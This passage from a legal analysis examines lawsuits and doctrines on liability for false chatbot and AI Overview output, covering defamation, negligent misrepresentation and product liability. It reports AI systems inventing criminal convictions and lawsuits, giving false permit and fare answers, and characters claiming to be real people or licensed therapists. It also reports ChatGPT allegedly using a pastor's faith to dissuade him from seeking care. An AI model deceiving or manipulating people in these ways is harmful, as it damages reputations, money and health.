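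Keene sued Google in an Illinois court, and the case moved to the federal court in Chicago. In January 2026 Google argued there that ordinary users would not take an AI Overview as fact, given its disclaimers, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026). Judge Thomas Durkin let part of the suit proceed in September. *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), an article on Bot Mutiny, a small website that covers AI lawsuits, reports that Durkin found a factual dispute over whether a disclaimer had appeared at all. He did not decide how much a disclaimer would matter. He classed Keene as a limited public figure, who must prove actual malice.

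Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October 2026. He alleges that an overview on 15 June 2026 again reported that he was serving life without parole, this time at Butner, North Carolina. He says other overviews between July and late September called him a drug and gun dealer and a former drug "kingpin", and reported a ten-year sentence for a conspiracy involving marijuana and weapons. Keene denies ever selling guns, facing a weapons charge or being a kingpin. He argues that seventeen months without reasonable correction show actual malice or reckless disregard for the truth.

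The claim about the life sentence is the most promising of these. If Google apologised for it in 2025, someone there knew it was false before it reappeared a year later. Google could answer that each overview is a new piece of text, and a repair for one search may not work for the next. That answer would be reasonable if Google had tried a filter of the kind Volokh proposes and the filter had missed an unusual wording, but poor if nobody had tried anything. The claims about guns and the drug trade are harder, because the 2025 complaints seem to have been about something else, and a court would have to separate the false details from any accurate ones.

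The amount Keene wants is unclear. One part of the complaint refers to at least $2.5 million and another to "$250.000.000" (punctuation in the original). Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October, and no later ruling has appeared.

### Wolf River Electric v. Google

Wolf River Electric, the trade name of LTL LED, LLC, installs solar panels in Minnesota. In September 2024, its employees found a Google AI Overview that said the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. The attorney general had never sued it. In the complaint, *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025), the company's lawyer, Nicholas Kasprowicz, examines the four pages the overview cited. One was the attorney general's announcement of a suit against other solar businesses, and Wolf River was not among the ten parties it listed. Another was a radio station's report of the same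 suit, which did not mention Wolf River either. The other two, a newspaper article about hidden fees and a customer review, did not report such a suit.

Different searches produced different versions of the story. One overview dated the lawsuit to April 2022 and another to March 2024. A third called Wolf River a lender, which it is not, and implied that it had been part of a settlement. Google's autocomplete added the word "lawsuit" to the company's name, prompting people who had never heard of the supposed case to look for it. As in the Munich publisher's case, comparing each overview with its cited pages would have exposed the mistake.

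Wolf River can point to customers who believed the overviews. It noticed an unusual number of cancelled contracts in late 2024, asked the customers why, and learned that they had read about the lawsuit on Google. One cancelled a $150,000 contract in March 2025 even after the chief executive explained that the story was false. In its complaint, Wolf River valued the contracts it had lost this way at $388,000. Its chief executive told the New York Times that competitors had also used the story to win customers.

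In March 2025 Wolf River wrote to Google that it had lost $24.7 million in 2024, and in June it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. The lower estimate is more than 280 times the value of the contracts named in the complaint. To recover anything close to that, Wolf River would have to show that many other people took their business elsewhere because of what they read in the overviews. It told Google that it was also entitled to presumed damages. But an attorney general's consumer fraud case is very probably a matter of public concern, and under *Gertz* the company would then have to prove actual malice to get presumed damages.

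Google moved Wolf River's case from state to federal court on 9 June 2025, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back in January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. A defendant must move a case within thirty days of learning that more than $75,000 is at stake, and Google had received Wolf River's letter about the $24.7 million on 14 March. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) explains that large companies often prefer federal judges, partly because they worry about local bias. But moving could also have deprived Google of Minnesota's strict anti-SLAPP law, which helps defendants get weak suits over speech dismissed early. The Daily Journal's *AI defamation suits test anti-SLAPP shields and speaker rights* notes that the law may not apply in federal court. There is no sign yet of a ruling on the merits.

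Wolf River is probably a private claimant, so negligence would be enough for liability. It also tried and failed to get Google to correct the error. Google's spokesman said the company had acted quickly to fix the problem, but when the New York Times checked in November 2025, a search still produced the false claim about a lawsuit and advice to file a complaint with the attorney general.

### MacIsaac v. Google

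In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after its organisers saw a Google AI Overview containing false claims that he had been convicted of sexual assault and of luring a child over the internet, and that he was on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised publicly. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in the Ontario Superior Court of Justice for at least C$1.5 million, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*.

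MacIsaac argues that a false accusation by a human spokesperson would justify large punitive damages, and that Google should not be less liable merely because software it created and controls published the accusation. This is nearly a pure form of the proxy view. But attributing the accusation to Google doesn't settle whether it should be punished, because a human spokesperson would have known that she was inventing the convictions. That difference matters less for ordinary compensation, because Canadian defamation law does not generally require a claimant to prove fault.

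Before the suit, Google said that AI Overviews change often and that it uses such mistakes to improve them. The false summary no longer appears. Google had not filed a defence when Search Engine Journal reported on the claim, and no ruling has appeared since.

### Stronger and weaker claims

The table compares the five cases on four points. Apart from the entries for *Walters*, much of it rests on what the claimants allege.

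| Case | Reader's reaction | Loss | Claimant | Notice before or during publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Walters* | Did not believe it | None, as he conceded | Public figure | No retraction request |
| *Starbuck* | Two unnamed people asked him about it | Emotional distress | Public figure | Posts from 2023, letters in 2025 |
| *Keene* | Named people saw it, reaction unclear | Not yet specified | Limited public figure | Complaints from May 2025, then an apology |
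| Wolf River | Customers cancelled contracts | $388,000 in contracts, far more claimed | Probably private | Attempts at correction, error still visible in November 2025 |
| *MacIsaac* | Organisers cancelled a concert | A concert and reputation | Musician (less important in Canada) | None reported before the cancellation |

A plaintiff who can prove a loss can usually also prove that a reader believed the statement, since a customer who cancels a contract because of an overview has shown that he believed it. Wolf River and MacIsaac can show both more clearly than Keene and Starbuck, which may limit what Keene and Starbuck can recover even if they prove that Google ignored them.

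Status and notice affect the proof of fault. A public figure who never complained will find it very hard to show that anyone at the company knew of the falsehood, so Keene and Starbuck depend on their complaints. Wolf River can win without that proof, but it still has to show negligence. Judging by *Walters*, the defendant's knowledge of errors in general will not be enough, and Wolf River will need evidence of a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. On these four points it has the strongest American claim. Volokh and several other experts told the New York Times that the claim looked particularly strong, partly because of Wolf River's documented losses.

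Court rulings may make such claims look less likely to succeed than they are. Nina Brown, who teaches media law at Syracuse University, expects companies to settle whenever they are vulnerable, because a verdict against one of them could prompt many more suits. If she is right, judges will mostly rule on the weaker cases, while stronger claims like Wolf River's will tend to end in confidential settlements.

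Orrin's claim would be closer to Wolf River's than to Walters's. He is a private person, the homeowner and her friends believed the sentence about him, and he can name the jobs he lost. But he cannot point to an ignored complaint, so in an American court he would need an expert to explain what the retailer or the developer should have done before the homeowner asked her question.

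## Negligent misrepresentation and the duty to people who rely on an answer

The homeowner, unlike Dale Orrin, believed the false statement that harmed her. The chatbot told her that a roof tank needed no permit, and the town fined her $2,000. She has no case for fraud, so her obvious claim is negligent misrepresentation. It lets people recover losses caused by false information that was given carelessly and that they were entitled to rely on.

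### What the homeowner has to prove

Canada's Supreme Court listed five elements of negligent misrepresentation in 1993, and a small-claims adjudicator at the Civil Resolution Tribunal applied them to a chatbot's answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). English and American courts look for much the same elements.

The statement must be untrue, inaccurate or misleading, as the permit sentence was. The retailer must also have owed the homeowner a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to be careful about what it told her. Most of the difficult cases are about this duty.

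The homeowner must then show that the retailer failed to take reasonable care, which a wrong answer alone does not prove. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and judges, published a legal statement on AI harms in July 2026. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, it suggests looking for carelessness in decisions about design, testing and deployment rather than in the output. She might show that the retailer never tested its chatbot on questions about permits, even though tank buyers were as likely to ask about permits as patients in Hamm were to ask about specialists.

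She must have reasonably relied on the answer. If she would have put up the tank without a permit whatever the chatbot told her, her claim fails. She must also have lost something as a result. Damages should put her where she would have been without the false statement. She would presumably have applied for a permit or given up the project, so she can claim the fine, less any permit fee she saved. Courts are sometimes reluctant to let someone pass a fine on to another person, though less so when the person fined broke the rule innocently.

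### A duty without a contract

A surveyor's customer can sue him for carelessness under their contract. From 1893, English judges generally refused to let anyone else sue him for carelessness. The House of Lords changed this in *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964).

Hedley Byrne, an advertising agency, had placed orders for a client on terms that made the agency liable for the cost. It wanted to know whether the client was financially sound, so its bank asked the client's bankers, Heller & Partners. Designing Buildings' *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd* recounts that Heller replied, in a report headed "without responsibility", that the client was good for ordinary business arrangements. The client failed to pay, and Hedley Byrne lost £17,000.

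Hedley Byrne lost the case too, because the heading protected Heller. But the judges held that without the heading a bank could owe a duty of care to a firm with which it had no contract, and this is now the leading case on careless statements. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* argues that Heller had not been careless.

Lord Reid thought that words needed a stricter rule than physical acts, and required a "special relationship" between the parties. Skrine's *Mind Your Words*, a law firm's summary, explains that such a relationship can arise when one person relies on another to take care over an answer, and the other knows or ought to know it. Someone who realises that a questioner is trusting him can decline to answer, or answer with a clear warning that he takes no responsibility. If he answers without a warning, he accepts a duty to take care. A company can also set up its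 chatbot to decline or add a warning.

Hedley Byrne was asking about a deal with someone else, but the duty is the same if the homeowner was about to buy a tank from the retailer. In a later case about an oil company's sales forecast for a petrol station, Lord Denning held that the principle also covers statements made while negotiating a contract, as the Estates Gazette reported.

### Why strangers usually cannot sue

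A careless sentence can harm many more people than a careless driver can, because any number of readers may lose money by acting on it. The classic statement of this concern comes from *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, which New York's highest court decided in 1931. Accountants had certified the balance sheet of a rubber importer and supplied 32 copies of it. The importer was insolvent. Ultramares, a lender the accountants had never dealt with, relied on the certificate to lend the importer money and lost it. Chief Judge Cardozo refused to hold the accountants liable to Ultramares for carelessness, because that could expose them to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He left open a claim for fraud.

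Cardozo accepted some claims by outsiders. Nine years earlier, in *Glanzer v. Shepard*, he had held public weighers liable to a buyer of beans, although the seller had hired them. The weighers knew the buyer would pay for the beans according to their certificate, so they could foresee who might lose money and roughly how much.

The House of Lords drew a similar line for English law in *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990). Caparo bought shares in Fidelity and then took it over, relying on audited accounts that it alleged the auditors had prepared carelessly. The judges held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty for these purchases, because an audit exists to help shareholders supervise the directors, not to help investors decide what to buy.

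Lord Bridge said that, for a duty to arise, the maker of a statement must know that it will reach the claimant, individually or as a member of an identifiable class, in connection with a particular transaction or kind of transaction. The maker must also know that the claimant is very likely to rely on it for that purpose. A statement put into "more or less general circulation" is different because strangers may use it for purposes the maker has no reason to expect. Cardozo had worried about the scale of liability, and Lord Bridge added that a duty to everyone would unfairly entitle the whole world to use a professional's expertise for its own ends.

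The duty can be limited to a single investment. Lord Bridge endorsed Lord Denning's analysis of an earlier case, in which accountants showed a company's accounts to a man who was thinking of investing. Denning would have held them liable for the £2,000 the man then invested, but not for the £200 he added after two months with the company.

The American counterpart is section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers financial loss. It applies to people who carelessly supply false information to guide others "in their business transactions", if they do so in the course of their business or employment, or in another transaction in which they have a financial interest. They are liable to the person or limited group they mean to guide, or know that the recipient means to guide. The loss must come from the transaction they had in mind or a substantially similar one. States differ,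 and a few have allowed claims by anyone whose reliance the speaker could foresee.

The retailer has a financial interest in its free answers if they help sell tanks. The word "business" in the rule is a problem for the homeowner, since she was improving her own garage. American courts have let home buyers use the rule, and buying a tank is at least a commercial transaction, but deciding whether to apply for a permit is further from what the rule describes.

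A chatbot's reply is much more like the bank's letter in *Hedley Byrne* than a set of published accounts. It goes to one person, who has usually just explained what she wants it for. A company with millions of users may face an enormous number of claims, but each would concern a reply with a known recipient and, usually, a stated purpose. Cardozo worried instead that one careless certificate could cause losses without any visible limit.

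Lord Bridge's requirement of knowledge is harder to satisfy, because no employee read the question. The best reply is that the retailer put the chatbot on its website for customers planning to buy building supplies, so it knew the class of people and the kind of transaction. It did not need to know that this particular homeowner had a garage.

### Innocent misrepresentation and the Act of 1967

If the homeowner bought the tank from the retailer after reading the reply, English law gives her two more options. A person who enters a contract because of the other party's false statement can generally have the contract undone, even if the other party was honest and careful (innocent misrepresentation). The retailer would take back the tank and refund the price, though the tank may be hard to return after coming through the garage roof. Undoing the purchase would not normally cover the fine. A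 judge can also refuse to undo a contract and award damages instead.

The second route is section 2(1) of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, which reverses the burden of proof. The seller must pay damages unless it proves that it believed the statement, on reasonable grounds, until the contract was made. The notes on the Act published by PacLII, a legal database, cite a case close to the homeowner's, *Gosling v Anderson* (1972), in which a seller's agent innocently gave wrong information about planning permission for a garage. According to the notes, buyers' damages are calculated in the same way as for fraud.

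| Claim in English law | Fault, and who must prove it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | The claimant proves knowledge, lack of belief or recklessness | Damages |
| Negligent misstatement | The claimant proves a duty and a lack of care | Damages |
| Section 2(1) of the 1967 Act | The other contracting party must prove a reasonable belief | Damages, measured as for fraud |
| Innocent misrepresentation | None | The contract undone, or damages instead if the judge prefers |

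A business that uses a chatbot could struggle to meet the requirement of actual belief. Nobody at the retailer believed anything about the town's rule on roof tanks, so on a literal reading of the Act the retailer would have no defence, however thoroughly it had tested the chatbot. A judge might accept a reasonable belief that the chatbot was generally accurate as enough, but the Act refers to belief in "the facts represented".

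The Act helps only people who contract with the party responsible for the statement. Young (2026) explains in *When chatbots mislead* that the false statement must come from the other party or its agent and must induce the contract. If the homeowner had asked a general-purpose assistant about permits and then bought her tank from the retailer, she could not use the Act against the retailer for the assistant's mistake.

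### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a traveller who had already flown could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the airline's policy, which did not allow applications after travel.

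Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto and a ticket back a few days later, then applied for the reduction within the week. The airline refused. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the link. Moffatt took the dispute to the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims in British Columbia.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The adjudicator, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. In a message to an academic mailing list titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hoyle adds that the argument would have failed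 even if the chatbot had been a person, because the airline had given it apparent authority to answer customers.

Rivers found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was a service provider and Moffatt was its customer. He found Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot reasonable because Air Canada could not explain why customers should trust one page of its website more than the chatbot, or check one part of the site against another. He rejected the airline's defence based on the terms of its tariff because it had not filed the relevant part.

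The finding on care is the least supported part of the decision. Rivers held that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate, but he had no evidence about how the airline had built or tested it, since Air Canada had told him nothing. He seems to have inferred carelessness from the wrong answer and its conflict with the airline's own page. That inference is fair against a company that offers no evidence, but a better-prepared airline might have described its testing and forced Moffatt to find a fault in it. Mark Walters lost to OpenAI partly because he had no evidence of what a careful company would have done.

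Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares as Rivers calculated them. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The damages seem to be C$20 too low. The decision lists the cost of the two tickets as C$1,630.36 instead of C$1,640.36, and the reduced fare to Toronto, including taxes and charges, as C$474.23 instead of C$464.23.

The tribunal's order has the same force as a court order once someone files it with the Provincial Court, but its reasoning binds no court. Business Law Today notes that this was "not a court decision". Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Rivers decided the case from written evidence without a hearing. Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, an article for English barristers, says the decision is the only authority directly on point and that Rivers cited no case for his finding of a duty.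 The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman (Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*) sees it as an incremental step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools. The step may be very small, because Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the chatbot may simply have retrieved a badly written answer.

### If she had asked a general-purpose assistant

Suppose the homeowner had put her question about permits to a general-purpose assistant from a company that sells no tanks and has no connection with her town. *Moffatt* would be of little help to her, because Rivers based the duty on a commercial relationship, and the airline was explaining its own fares to its own passenger.

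One argument against a duty is that people ask chatbots about too many things. A chatbot's developer cannot study the building rules of every town, and a duty to take care over every answer would come close to the duty to everyone, for every purpose, that Lord Bridge rejected. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks developers are unlikely to be "making a statement" to users, and expects claims to focus on businesses that use chatbots to deal with customers. In the Taskforce's view, a company that merely passes on text as AI-generated, without knowing or believing anything about it, is probably not responsible for its accuracy. The Taskforce's statement isn't law, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) expects English judges to find it persuasive.

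The Privy Council (1970) rejected a claim by Clive Evatt, who had asked his insurance company for free advice about investing in an associated business. The majority held that a company which neither gives such advice for a living nor claims the necessary skill need only answer honestly. Lord Reid, who had sat in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented, and later English judges have tended to prefer his view. A building-supplies retailer could use the majority's argument more easily to defend an answer about permits than one about roof loads.

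A developer whose business is answering questions would find that argument harder to make. Wong argues that if a company markets a chatbot as an "intelligent assistant", its duty may extend to the information and advice one would expect from a human secretary. He adds that a person who gave detailed legal advice for a fee could not escape every duty with a general disclaimer. On this view, the scope of the developer's duty depends on what it promises users. This seems the better argument when the user pays and the company advertises help with the kind of question she asked. It is much weaker when the assistant is free and the question concerns an obscure local rule, because even a good secretary would probably have needed to check with the town hall.

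That telephone call also affects whether the homeowner's reliance was reasonable. Air Canada set its own fares, so Moffatt could reasonably treat anything on its website as the airline's word. The retailer did not make the permit rule, and the homeowner could have checked it with an independent authority a few minutes away. In her favour, the answer was short and unqualified, it dealt with exactly what she had asked, and it appeared on the website of a company that sells to people doing this kind of work. People ask such questions to avoid having to call. If she had asked the general-purpose assistant, the answer would still have been unqualified and specific to her question, but it would not have come from such a company's website.

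The homeowner might recover part of her $2,000 even if she was partly at fault. The Taskforce accepts that English judges could reduce damages for a user's share of the fault, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the age of AI* notes that a reduction is less likely for private users than for commercial ones.

### Suits over legal advice

A Californian business owner who designs bridal wear sued OpenAI in federal court on 7 July 2026 for negligent and intentional misrepresentation, among other claims (*Craddock v. OpenAI*). She had bought a premium ChatGPT subscription in 2025 and used it to draft confidentiality agreements for manufacturers. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she alleges that the agreements were incomplete or inconsistent and left her designs poorly protected. No ruling has appeared so far.

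She has a stronger case on duty than the homeowner would have against a free assistant, because she paid, she was acquiring documents for her business, and she alleges that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a capable business assistant. She also complains about OpenAI's marketing as well as ChatGPT's output. People at the company presumably approved the marketing, so for that part of the claim she does not have to show that ChatGPT's output counts as OpenAI's own statements.

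Reliance looks like her weak point. One night in July 2025 she questioned ChatGPT from midnight until 5 a.m. about whether it was telling the truth, then had it "sign" a contract promising to tell the truth. She is also suing for breach of that contract. OpenAI could answer that someone who demands a written promise of honesty already has serious doubts, and that a promise from the program she doubted should not have removed them. Her loss is also vague. The newspaper's account mentions commercial risk, delay and vulnerable intellectual property, but no manufacturer that copied a design.

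A second suit over legal advice shows who falls outside this kind of claim. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim against the insurer Nippon Life in January 2024. About a year later she uploaded a letter from her lawyer to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted". Daily Journal's *ChatGPT on trial* reports Nippon's allegation that ChatGPT told her she was. She then dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case, but the judge refused.

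Nippon, which had to respond to Dela Torre's filings, sued OpenAI in March 2026 for interference with the settlement, abuse of process and the unlicensed practice of law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026). Nippon would have had a weak claim for negligent misrepresentation, because Dela Torre, not Nippon, had believed and acted on what ChatGPT wrote. In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026).

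## Treating a false answer as a defective product

The neighbour with the broken leg never read the chatbot's reply. In the United States he could sue under the rule on careless information that causes physical harm, but he would have to prove that someone was careless. Product liability law might not require that proof. It makes a manufacturer pay for injuries caused by a defect in its product, and it protects bystanders as well as buyers. The fourth answer is to apply this law to the chatbot and treat the false sentence about the roof as a defect in something a company sold.

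### Three kinds of defect

American law recognises three kinds of defect. A ladder has a manufacturing defect if it differs from what its maker intended, for example because a rung is cracked. The maker is liable even if it inspected every rung with all possible care. A ladder has a design defect if it matches the plans but the plans are unsafe. It has a warning defect if the label leaves out something people need to know to use it safely, such as the maximum load.

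Courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, it is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and in many states the injured person has to show that the manufacturer could have used a reasonable alternative design. California uses both tests, but under its risk-benefit test, once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

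The sentence about the roof is harder to call a manufacturing defect than the cracked rung, even though it too was one bad result among many good ones. The same program gave other customers correct answers, and the developer had no plan of the right answer for this garage to compare it with. If every false sentence were a manufacturing defect, the company would have to pay for each one that injured somebody, whatever it had done to prevent them. Judge Cason refused to reach that result through negligence in *Walters*, and other judges would probably be just as reluctant to reach it through product liability.

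The design tests fit better. An ordinary customer might well expect a building supplier's chatbot not to approve a load it cannot calculate. But expectations fall as people learn that chatbots make things up, so the consumer expectations test could protect a company more as its errors become better known. Under the risk-benefit test, the neighbour could argue that the chatbot should have asked for the size of the joists or declined to answer. Measured error rates might help him show that such a design was feasible.

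A design claim of this kind is less strict than the phrase "strict liability" suggests, because the neighbour needs much the same expert evidence as he would for negligence. But it still helps him, because the jury judges the chatbot rather than the people who built it, so the developer can't win merely by showing that its engineers were as careful as everyone else's.

### Mushrooms, charts and horseradish

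These tests matter only if the chatbot or its answer is a product. Courts have usually treated words differently from things. The leading American case is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Two people went mushroom hunting in 1988 with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate what they had picked, and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They alleged that the book was misleading about how to identify the most deadly species. Putnam had not written or edited the book, but had bought finished copies from a British publisher.

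Judge Sneed divided a book into the paper and print, which may be a product, and the ideas and expression, which are not. He accepted the usual reasons for strict liability, including that the businesses that make and sell dangerous products can best bear the cost of injuries. But he thought it should not apply to words, because authors who had to guarantee their advice might stop giving it. The mushroom hunters suggested limiting the rule to books that teach dangerous physical activities, but Sneed thought it would be impossible to draw that line.

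He also rejected their negligence claim, because a publisher has no duty to check the accuracy of its books unless it takes on that duty. He contrasted this with *Good Housekeeping*, a magazine that faced liability after a product it had tested and given a seal of approval turned out to be defective.

The mushroom hunters had a better argument in cases about aeronautical charts. In *Aetna v. Jeppesen* (1981), the figures on an airport approach chart were correct, but two drawings of the same size used very different scales, which could mislead a pilot who only glanced at it. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), the chart accurately reproduced a landing procedure that the government had designed badly. The same appeals court held in both cases that the charts were products, and in *Brocklesby* it upheld strict liability even though the mistake was the government's.

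Sneed replied that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, whereas the encyclopedia was like a book on how to use a compass. A compass that malfunctions and leads someone over a cliff is defective, he explained, even if it doesn't explode in his hand. Sneed added that software might be comparable to a chart if it fails to produce the result it was designed for.

His distinction is less clear than it sounds, because the charts and the encyclopedia both described natural features to people doing something dangerous. The better reason for it may be how much judgment the reader is expected to use. A pilot in cloud has to follow the chart and can't compare it with the ground, while someone with a field guide compares each description with the mushroom in her hand and decides for herself. Even so, comparing them does little to protect her if the description is wrong.

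A case about horseradish had a similar result under European law. On 31 December 2016 the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a health tip by a member of a religious order who wrote a daily column on herbal medicine. He recommended treating rheumatic pain by leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when he should have said minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction.

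The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021) held that the newspaper was not a defective product. It treated the advice as a service and the newspaper as merely its medium. The advice concerned horseradish rather than the newspaper's presentation or use, so it was not one of the newspaper's own characteristics. The reader could still sue under other rules, such as those on fault. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, agrees with the result but not with all of the arguments for it.

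A chatbot's answer is hard to place in either category. The sentence about the roof resembles a chart, because the homeowner typed in measurements and received a result for her own garage, as she might have from a load calculator, and had no easy way to check it. The sentence about the permit could have come from a builder's handbook, which under *Winter* would not be a product. The sentence about Orrin is a statement about a person, and Sneed left such statements to libel law.

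The reasoning in *KRONE* also fits a chatbot less well than a newspaper. The columnist wrote the tip, and the newspaper that printed it would have been the same newspaper with a different tip. A chatbot composes its answers itself, which is what people use it for. If those answers are regularly wrong about loads, it is natural to call that a characteristic of the chatbot. But Sneed's worry about authors still has some force, because a developer that had to guarantee every answer might switch off advice on cutting trees and keeping bees, most of which is correct and useful.

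### Separating the app from its words

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida tried to avoid this choice by separating defects in a chatbot app from the ideas and expressions in it. Sewell Setzer III, who was fourteen, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. Conway let most of the claims proceed, assuming, as is usual at that stage, that Garcia's allegations were true.

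The company argued that its app was a service. Conway agreed that courts generally do not count ideas, words and information as products, but noted that they were split on whether virtual platforms such as social media sites are products. She relied partly on a Florida case in which a Lyft driver hit a man, who claimed that the design of Lyft's app had distracted the driver. The judge there treated the app as a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from any idea expressed in it.

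Garcia objected both to what the characters had written to her son about sex and suicide and to the app's design. The app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the design. She reasoned that even if the conversations were what harmed him, the design had made them possible. She also allowed the claim that Google was liable as the maker of a component.

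The law professor Eric Goldman thinks this distinction is an illusion. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he argues that nobody can discuss the defects of such an app without discussing what it does, and that design choices are a form of expression. He thinks intangible things are never products. He also warns that the ruling on Google could create liability for any company that lets others build on its model.

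Goldman's objection is weaker against a missing age check, which anyone can identify without reading a conversation, than against a false answer, which is a defect only because of what it expresses. But some precautions do not depend on which answer is true. A rule that the chatbot must know the size of the joists before it answers a question about a roof would apply equally to "will bear" and "will not bear". A judge who followed Conway could treat the lack of such a rule as a design defect without making the company guarantee the answer. It would be much harder to treat the invented conviction as a design defect, unless the proposed design declined all questions about named people's criminal records.

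Part of *Garcia* did concern false statements. Garcia alleged that many characters, when asked, insisted they were real people, and that others claimed to be licensed therapists. Conway let this claim proceed under Florida's law against deceptive trade practices, which does not require a product. She held that Garcia had properly alleged that the humanlike design harmed her son, who believed the characters were real.

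No jury or appeals court will review the ruling. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several such lawsuits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The district court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*. Other claimants can therefore use the ruling as a persuasive argument, but it does not bind other courts.

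### The pastor's suit over medical advice

Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on 22 July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking treatment for symptoms that preceded a life-threatening blood clot in his lungs, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice* describes the suit as reportedly the first to claim that a general-purpose chatbot gave harmful medical advice.

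Winters's lawyers attribute the false advice to ChatGPT's design. According to FindLaw, they allege that OpenAI built ChatGPT to remember details about its users and adapt its replies to them so that they would keep coming back. ChatGPT stored Winters's health details and religious beliefs, and he says it used his faith to manipulate him. MLex's *ChatGPT's advice led to nearly fatal health crisis, Florida pastor alleges* (2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of negligence and of practising medicine without a licence. In a statement printed in MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT’s medical advice nearly killed him* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor and should never be a substitute for medical care. No ruling has appeared so far.

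Winters has a clear advantage over most people who have sued over false AI output because he suffered a physical injury. California's design tests also help him. His difficulty will be connecting the defect to the harm. A chatbot that remembered nothing about him could have given the same bad advice, in which case ChatGPT's memory did not cause his injury. His case would be stronger if he could show that ChatGPT mentioned his faith when it talked him out of seeing a doctor, or that a version without stored details would have told him to go to hospital.

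Winters could also propose a simpler alternative design, a chatbot that tells anyone who describes such symptoms to get urgent care. That would address the advice directly, but it is also a claim about what ChatGPT should have told him. OpenAI could then cite *Winter* and argue that he is really complaining about information. Winters could answer that the mushroom hunters in that case read the same page as everyone else, while ChatGPT took in his symptoms and produced advice for him alone. That is closer to what a medical device does.

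### A service judged by fault

The Hangzhou Internet Court, which hears online disputes in eastern China, treated a chatbot as a service rather than a product in a case over an ordinary hallucination. Song and Wu (2026) set out the court's reasoning in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first tort suit over a generative AI hallucination"), a report for the newspaper of the Supreme People's Court.

On 29 June 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The reply contained false information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot replied that the campus did exist and offered 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) in compensation if it was wrong. Liang then showed it the university's admissions information. The chatbot acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan.

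The judges held first that the promise of compensation bound nobody. A program is not a legal person, so it could not make a promise itself or act as the company's agent or messenger. The company also had not used the program to communicate its own decision or indicated that it would stand by whatever the program generated. The judges added that neither social convention nor business practice gave Liang good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.

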